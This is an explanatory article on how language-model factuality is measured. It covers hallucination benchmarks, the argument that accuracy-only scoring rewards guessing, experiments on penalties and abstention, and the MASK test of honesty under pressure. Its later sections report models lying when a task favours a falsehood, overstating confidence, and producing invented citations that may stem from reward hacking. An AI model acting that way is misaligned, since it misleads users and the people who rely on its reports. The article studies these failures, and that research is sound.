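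*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television. OpenAI chose the questions to be hard for the best models of the time. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each question must have a single answer that doesn't change over time and has supporting evidence. Another language model compares the response with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA's combined score is the harmonic mean, an average closer to the lower figure, of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. Model A scores 50 and model B scores 58. Short questions are easy to grade, but the paper leaves open whether a model that answers them accurately will also be accurate in long answers.

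SimpleQA's answer key contained mistakes, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides a corrected set of 1,000 questions, with better instructions for the automatic grader. Scores on the smaller set are less precise. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.5 points on the original 4,326 questions. The correction is probably worth the lost precision, since adding questions reduces the effect of chance but not of errors in the answer key.

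*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers more specialised knowledge, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An automated agent built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page. At launch, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On this scale, which runs from −100 to 100, model A would get 0 and model B 35.

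### How the most accurate model can have a high "hallucination rate"

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured on AA-Omniscience, at 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because they have different denominators. Accuracy is a share of all the questions, whereas the hallucination rate is a share of only those the model didn't get right:

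hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

Fable 5.1 failed to answer 32.8% of the questions correctly, and it gave false answers to 72.6% of those, so it answered about 24% of all the questions falsely, not 73%.

The previous model, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the net score stayed at about 43.

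A model's hallucination rate can rise even when it makes no more errors, because the denominator includes only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. If one gets 40 right and abstains on 40, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. If the other gets 75 right and abstains on 5, its rate is 20 out of 25, or 80%, even though it answered 35 more questions correctly.

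The measure is still useful, because it estimates how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes it as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined. But this description assumes a model should have declined every question it got wrong, which is too strict. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 90 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, and most users would want all of those answers. Its hallucination rate is still 100%, because it answered the other ten questions wrongly and declined none.

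A model that knows very little can still get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to. Before the October 2026 update, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Accuracy is harder to improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) has generally found that, among models whose files are public, larger ones are more accurate on this test.

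Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each measure counts. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). With those weights, B would beat A by a wide margin, even though accuracy counts for more, because A's non-hallucination rate is zero.

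### Checking long answers claim by claim

Most chatbot answers are longer than a date or a name and may contain both true and false claims. For FActScore, in 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues split model-written biographies into short claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues automated a similar procedure with a system called SAFE. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, searches Google for evidence and decides whether the results support it.

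The score depends on how the checker divides the answer into claims. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Marlsea's library opened in 1911 with 4,000 books and a grant from Andrew Carnegie", and only the part about Carnegie is false. If the checker counts the date, the number of books and the grant as three claims, two are true and the score is 67%. If it also counts "Marlsea has a library" as a claim, three out of four are true and the score for the same answer rises to 75%.

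A claim can also be true even if the tester finds no source for it, since Wikipedia omits many true facts about obscure people. Scoring a model by the share of its claims that are supported rewards short answers, because the model can write one safe sentence and stop. Wei and colleagues therefore also gave credit for the number of supported facts, up to the number the tester thinks a reader would want.

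Testers can measure the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a major false claim, and the two measures can rank models differently. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for its 2025 models, gives both figures for answers to real users' requests. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were incorrect than of GPT-4o's (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). These gaps are small and may be due to chance. The newer gpt-5-thinking did much better on both measures, at 4.5% and 4.8%.

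Small error rates per claim can add up in a long answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one false claim.

### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, removing questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest listed net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

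Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Fable 5.1's scores imply 68% right and 22% wrong. Excluding partial answers, Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it answered, and Fable 5.1 about 76%. Carbon differs from Fable 5.1 in the same way as model B differs from model A. A user who can easily check answers may prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets nine more questions right per hundred, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check.

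These scores are a large improvement. When the test began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The higher accuracy means the model wasn't simply declining more questions across the board.

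The same model can get quite different scores on the same test. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale, but Fable 5.1's net score in Artificial Analysis's September test was about 43. This 14-point gap is larger than the 8 points between first and third place in version 1.1. Anthropic used only the public questions, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the public and private questions in version 1.1 gave almost the same average score across 86 models. The safeguards may matter more, since Fable 5.1 passes some flagged requests to older models. Settings and grading may also have differed.

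These AA-Omniscience scores are all for models without web search. With search, models can find much of what they can't answer from memory. BrowseComp tests this with questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was more accurate than Opus 5 on AA-Omniscience, so higher accuracy without search doesn't always mean higher accuracy with it. The BrowseComp scores give only the share of right answers, so they don't show whether Astra got the other 8.5% wrong or declined to answer.

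The same announcement lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. The 4.2% probably measures something different from Artificial Analysis's 51%, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI writes that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. That matches the ratio of the two scores, which suggests that the benchmark measures how often models make this kind of error.

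That figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and was back at 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told her that OpenAI's technical report didn't give the number of test items. For a rate of 4.2%, the margin of error would be about 1.8 points either way with 500 items and 0.6 with 5,000.

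### Wrong keys and disputed facts

As models improve, errors in the answer key matter more. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that knows every fact will score about 97%, and a model that has learned the same mistakes as the key may score higher. A gap of two points between leading models could be due to errors in the key.

The automatic grader adds its own errors. Suppose the key gives a town's population as 12,400 and the model answers "about 12,000". Whether this counts as correct depends on how much rounding the grader allows, so two graders may score it differently. An answer such as "1911, though some sources give 1909" is also hard to grade, because a strict grader may treat the second date as a hedge, while a historian might think it the best answer available.

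Tests such as SimpleQA largely avoid disputed facts by requiring each question to have a single answer. This makes the scores easier to trust but leaves out many questions people ask. For example, estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic range from about 17 million to 100 million. A good answer gives the range and explains why it is so wide. A model that confidently gives one number may still do well on these tests because they contain no questions like this.

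### Hard questions and ordinary ones

Testers choose hard questions because easy ones no longer separate the best models. The resulting error rates are much higher than most users will encounter, and the models may rank differently in ordinary use. Suppose 95% of the questions people ask are easy and 5% are hard. One model gets 99% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, or 96% overall. A second gets 97% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, or 95% overall. A test of only hard questions would put the second model ahead by 20 points, though the first makes fewer mistakes in ordinary use.

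FACTS Parametric, one of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts with questions that reflect what many users want to know. Its designers kept only those that were still difficult for models and whose answers Wikipedia supports. The test covers subjects people ask about, but its error rate is not the error rate for the questions they usually ask.

OpenAI also tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was much less likely to repeat the one the user had reported. OpenAI warns that the error rates are far higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations in which a model had already failed. That choice can also distort the comparison if many of the reported errors were Sol's, because the test would then contain more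 of Sol's weak points than of Astra's. The test can include only errors that someone noticed, so it is of little use for measuring false answers that everyone believed.

The pharmacist could get a more relevant figure by taking a random sample of the questions her staff ask, putting them to the chatbot with its usual documents and settings, and having an expert check every answer. If 200 questions produced no errors, she could be about 95% confident that the error rate for such questions was below 1.5%. If the staff ask 1,000 questions a month, there could still be up to 15 wrong doses a month.

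## Why models guess, and how scoring can discourage it

By checking a sample of answers, the pharmacist could learn how often her chatbot is wrong, but not why it answers questions it could have declined. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that early training makes some false statements hard to avoid, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing. They published the article in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI.

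### Writing true statements and recognising them

The argument starts from the idea that writing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will therefore write some false ones.

To make this precise, imagine a finite set of plausible statements. Some are valid, meaning that they are true or amount to "I don't know", and the rest are errors. A tester tosses a coin. On heads she draws a valid statement, picking common ones as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from. On tails she picks one of the errors at random. The model has to classify the statement as valid or not. Kalai and colleagues get this verdict from any language model by looking at the probability it gives the statement. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set, the verdict is "valid". Otherwise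 it is "error". They prove that

error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model produces is an error. *m* is the share of the tester's statements that the model misclassifies, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it rates above 1/|*E*| and their total probability in the source of the training text.

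The factor of 2 comes from the coin toss. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the tester draws it with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|), because half her draws are valid statements. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to *m*. The model can also wrongly reject valid statements. If it is calibrated, the statements it rates as unlikely have about the same total probability in the model as in the source. But the model gives each valid statement in this group very little probability, so most of the total goes to errors.

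Suppose the statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model's training text didn't include the correct date. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is wrong only on heads, and wrong every time, so *m* is one half. There is one valid statement and *δ* is zero, so the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual chance of writing a wrong date is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

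The bound also covers other causes of error, such as a model that represents a problem badly. In its preprint, OpenAI reports that it asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and got 2 or 3 each time. The model reads tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Facts that appear only once

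Kalai and colleagues link a model's error rate on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a model trained only on that text to make errors on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, including 20 from species she has seen only once. Turing's method estimates that about one in five of the birds she sees next will be from a species new to her. Similarly, if one in five birthday statements in the training text is the only one about that person, about one in five further birthday statements from the same source will be about someone whose birthday the training text never gave. The model has to guess those dates, and almost every guess will be wrong.

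The errors need not fall on the facts that appear once. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and makes errors only on facts it hasn't seen. Its error rate is still about 20%, which shows that the estimate can't be much improved.

In full, the result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

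error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion training examples. For a million it is under 8%, because the term with √*N* is much larger.

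The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer, chosen at random, which can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they do in the source of the text. Real text contains mistakes, which should make models less accurate than the theorem suggests. But many facts aren't random. A model that has never read where someone was born may get the country right from the person's name.

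Invented references are harder to explain by singletons. A published article usually appears in many reference lists and on its authors' web pages, so few articles should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They also report that a 2026 empirical study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely corroborates the link between singletons, calibration and errors.

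### Why errors are not inevitable

These results apply to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This stage pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later stages train the model for other goals, so *δ* can grow and the lower limit on errors can disappear.

OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a program that answers questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise writes "I don't know". It never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of *δ*, because it declines far more often than the people who wrote the training text. A system can decline most questions and still follow the usual advice that models should be calibrated, for example by being right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

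Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't be enough by itself to stop a model from guessing. A model that imitates the text learns how often people decline to answer, but people decline questions they can't answer rather than questions the model can't answer.

### When a guess pays

Later training could teach a model to decline in the right places, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

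*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

A guess has an expected score above zero only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. With a penalty of 1, the same guess loses 0.99 points on average.

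For the earlier example, in which model A got 50 questions right and 50 wrong while model B got 45 right, 10 wrong and abstained on 45, the scores are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 35 |
| 3 | 75% | −100 | 15 |

With a penalty of 9, which makes the threshold 90%, even B would score −45. It was right on only 82% of the questions it answered, so it should have answered fewer. A model that declined every question would score 0, higher than both.

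The tester can also reward abstaining instead of penalising errors. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives as a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

Penalties for guessing are old, and several school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model given the rule can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do. If the rule is hidden, the model has to apply the same level of caution to every test, and whenever a test counts only right answers, a model that abstains when unsure will score lower than one that guesses.

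### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, where models repair software, a faulty repair and an admission of failure both score zero. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a false answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

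The survey is good evidence of what well-known scores reward, though ten benchmarks are a small sample and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. It doesn't measure how strongly those scores influence developers. That influence has limits, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA.

Some tests, including AA-Omniscience, already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic reported the same kind of net score for Claude Opus 4.6. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for each wrong answer from products that search documents before answering, which makes the confidence threshold for answering 80%. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it is meant to measure how they behave as sold. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) states its penalties but omits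 the right answer from the options, so a model can avoid losing points only by abstaining.

### A check that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring could discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. They put all the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. The safeguard had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and "I don't know" if they didn't.

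The table shows the average score per question without and with the check.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
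| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for all four models. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points, but the scores imply that it also cut the model's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers.

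With open rubrics, the check raised every score. However, the researchers used a different check for the column with no penalty. Abstaining made no sense without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The gains in that column therefore don't show that a check that makes models abstain can improve accuracy.

Even when the models weren't told about the penalty, a penalty of 1 was enough to favour the check. For GPT-5 and Grok 4, the gain from the check was much larger than when they were told. Telling the models about the penalty also raised their scores without any check, most of all for Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

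An open rubric can also elicit correct answers that a cautious model would otherwise not give. With no stated rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. With instructions to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the scoring rule. They would have scored higher if they had declined every question. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid a negative score.

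### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Other researchers have found that models respond even less to penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties for wrong answers ranging from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident.

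Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also found that abstention hardly changed as penalties rose to 100. They then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this improved the results of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero, so even their stated confidence was too high.

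A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily following the confidence threshold in its prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, which abstained on 20% of short factual questions at a threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, the models ignored the threshold, and raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention slightly, by 0.8 percentage points.

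Without the extra line, some decisions were inconsistent. One version declined up to 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. A model that applied the rule and had fixed confidence in its answers would not do that.

These findings don't contradict Kalai and colleagues' results, because the models, questions and wording all differed, and Moon tested no leading models. Together, the two sets of results show that testers should vary the penalty and check which questions a model declines. A score at only one penalty could reward a model that abstains because of the phrasing.

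### Whether rewards cause guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that rewards affect how readily a model guesses, and that benchmark scores affect which rewards developers choose. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether scoring can discourage guessing by training copies of a small model on competition mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 6.25% wrong, while its share of right answers fell only from about 89% to 88%. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong but abstained on 34% of the problems. In a parallel experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

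Each of these models learned one level of caution. A single model trained with the penalty stated in the question responded to it only weakly and performed worse than the specialized models. This is a problem for the open-rubric proposal, which needs one model that can adjust to many penalties.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect of rewards in models that others had already trained. On 900 questions about law, medicine and other research, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% before the later stages of training and 56.7% after them. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the fully trained models. Rewarding answers that look well sourced would produce this pattern, but the later stages also teach models to follow instructions, and a model that obeys a request for citations will produce some whether or not it knows any. Naboulsi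 concludes that rewards may be a cause, but that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

The main evidence for the second link, from benchmarks to developers' choices, is that companies advertise their scores and use them to select models. The link is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it by changing a leaderboard and observing what developers did next.

### Questions without a stated penalty

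People rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a factual question. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with hidden scoring rules have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use in this respect. A company could state the threshold in the standing instructions its chatbot receives with every question, but it would still have to choose one. Someone may ask for a film title and a drug dose in the same conversation, and a good assistant should be more careful about the dose without being told. An open rubric doesn't test that judgement, because it specifies how careful to be.

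Caution learned under a stated rule may also be fragile. Moon trained one small model to answer or abstain according to the threshold stated in the question. With a threshold of 75%, the model answered only 1% of the questions. It answered more than 90% of them when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words," which a user might write simply to get a short reply.

Another limit is that answers don't always fit the categories of right, wrong and abstained. According to OpenAI's preprint, Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn. "Sometime in autumn" would therefore be true and more useful than "I don't know", but a grader who wants a date might mark it wrong or count it as an abstention. The same goes for "I'd guess 1911". Kalai and colleagues call the three categories deliberately simple and would like tests to handle such answers.

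Scoring is more complicated for systems that act as well as answer, because they can hold back without telling the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out, and found that they did so silently in 17.8% of the runs where they should have held back. The test counts this as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. Counting it as a success would raise one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24 percentage points on the main measure and noticeably change the ranking of the 17 models.

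### Guessing and indifference to truth

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the whole account rests on a mistake. A person who guesses could have kept quiet, they say, but a language model has to produce a next token and has no representation of what it doesn't know. They conclude that rewards can change the style of its output but not the cause of its errors. They propose using an outside program to check each claim and make the system abstain if the program can't confirm it.

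A model that predicts tokens can still abstain, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens. Abstaining is useful if the model does it on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and there is evidence that some models use internal signals to do this. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the models' confidence in their answers. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the other factors they tested, such as the subject of the question.

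They also altered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was deciding. Pushing the activations in a "high confidence" direction made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more. The researchers found that direction by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with cases in which it barely did, so the direction may partly represent a preference for answering rather than confidence. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models have nothing to base an abstention on. Ackermann and Emanuilov have better support for doubting that rewards can remove every error, since even Mohamadi and colleagues' cautious mathematics model made some.

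Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who hold that language models are indifferent to truth, could accept most of what Kalai and colleagues write about the first stage of training. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no separate notion of truth. It counts whatever the training documents contain as fact, so a model that repeated a mistake from them would not be hallucinating. This is close to the view that a language model reproduces what people write and is right only to the extent that they are.

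The account of guessing fits their charge less well. Like Cova's exam student, a model rewarded for accuracy gives answers that depend on the truth, but it is not rewarded for showing which answers are guesses. The model therefore misrepresents its confidence, a fault that penalizing errors can reduce.

An error penalty is no help when raters can't check the answers, though, because they don't know which ones to penalise.

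## Tests for misrepresentation of belief, confidence and sources

An accuracy test, with or without an error penalty, compares an answer with a key. It therefore gives full marks to a correct answer even if the model guessed it or gave a false reference for it.

To detect misrepresentation, a tester has to compare the answer with something besides the facts. Testers can check for misrepresented belief by comparing the answer with the same model's output when nobody is pressing it. They check expressed confidence against how often answers worded that way are correct, and they check claims about a source against the page the answer cites.

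### Belief: what a model says under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They wrote 1,500 examples and kept 500 of them private, to see whether developers were tuning models to the public ones. Each example concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then has four steps:

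1. The model gets a realistic task in which a false statement would help, such as drafting a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. The testers ask the model about the same fact in neutral terms, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions, to see whether the answers fit together.
3. A second language model reads the replies and records what each one commits the model to. "Some people say" counts as no commitment.
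4. A program compares the results. If the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, the model has lied. If the neutral answers contradict the facts, the model is inaccurate.

The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with what it writes under pressure, for example in a press statement. If the correct figure is 11.4%, a model that gives it when asked neutrally but writes "below 5%" in the press statement is accurate but dishonest, while a model that answers "4%" both times is honest, though wrong. If the model avoids the question under pressure, or has no consistent neutral answer, neither is counted as a lie.

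Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. These are five of them, with figures as percentages of all examples:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no clear belief | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.2 | 49.2 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
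| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.9 | 15.4 | 68.7 | 20.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest more often than any other model tested, but in fewer than half of the examples. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples when given one attempt at each, and on 63% at least once when given ten.

The best-known result is that larger models, as measured by the computing power used to train them, tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy (where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly) and −0.60 with honesty.

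The scoring accounts for part of that second figure. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score well because it has no belief to contradict. The smallest Qwen model scores 84.6%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%, mainly because it evaded or had no clear belief on more than two-thirds of the examples. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared on the stricter measure, which counts a lie in any of ten attempts.

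The more modest claim that larger models are not more honest still holds after this correction. Among examples in which a Qwen2.5 model had a clear belief and made a clear statement, the smallest model contradicted its belief 49% of the time and the largest 68%, though the largest was three times as accurate overall.

These percentages are not estimates of how often chatbots lie in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, which publishes the leaderboard, the prompt writers tested their prompts on particular models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find prompts that worked. Most of the prompts apply pressure indirectly, but about half of those in the disinformation category openly ask for the falsehood. A user who asks for a false press release and gets one has not been misled, though the people who read it may be. The method can be used on the models of late 2026 because it requires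 only a model's replies, not access to its internal workings, but the existing results can't be carried over to those models.

### Whether consistent answers are beliefs

A lie requires a belief, so a sceptic can object that MASK shows only that models say different things in different settings, which actors also do without lying.

Ren and colleagues accept that people still dispute whether models have beliefs in the human sense. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when not under pressure, provided that the answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. Their example is a model that names Paris as the capital of France and also directs a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. They cite research in which models kept an internal map of a game board or reused a stored fact across many prompts. They found that larger models passed the consistency checks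 more often, as one would expect if those models had more settled information.

Consistency alone is weak evidence, however, because a model that has read the same misconception many times will repeat it consistently. The indirect questions are a better check than the repetitions, because a memorised sentence may not help the model answer a related question. But there are only two indirect questions, and none for numerical facts.

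The neutral answer may not be the model's belief either, since "helpful assistant" might be just another role it plays, as it does when writing the press statement. The best reason for preferring the neutral answer is that it is usually right. GPT-4o's neutral answers were correct on nearly 79% of the examples, so that setting draws out the best information the model has, whether or not we call it belief.

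After GPT-4o had responded under pressure, Ren and colleagues took it out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the test's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases, which the researchers take as further evidence that the test has found real lies. But a model could give the same replies by comparing the old statement with what it would say now, even if it had not represented the statement as false when it made it. The Bullshit Index similarly uses the model's answer to a direct question as a stand-in for belief.

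Calling this a lie therefore goes beyond what the test can establish. The test does show that a model can give the right answer when asked plainly, yet assert something else when the task favours a falsehood. The press statement misleads readers whether or not it is a lie, but an accuracy test would have recorded only the right answer.

### Confidence: how sure an answer sounds

Most chatbot answers don't state confidence as a percentage, so readers judge it from the wording. Testing that wording requires one group of people to read the answers and estimate, without checking, how likely each is to be right, and another group to check them.

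Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers, 150 stated without a hedge and 50 beginning "I think". Readers expect 90% of the unhedged answers and 60% of the hedged ones to be right. Fact-checkers find that 105 of the unhedged answers (70%) and 30 of the hedged ones (60%) are right. Readers therefore judge the hedged answers accurately but overestimate the reliability of the unhedged ones by 20 percentage points. The chatbot's overall accuracy, 67.5%, does not measure how well readers' expectations match its reliability.

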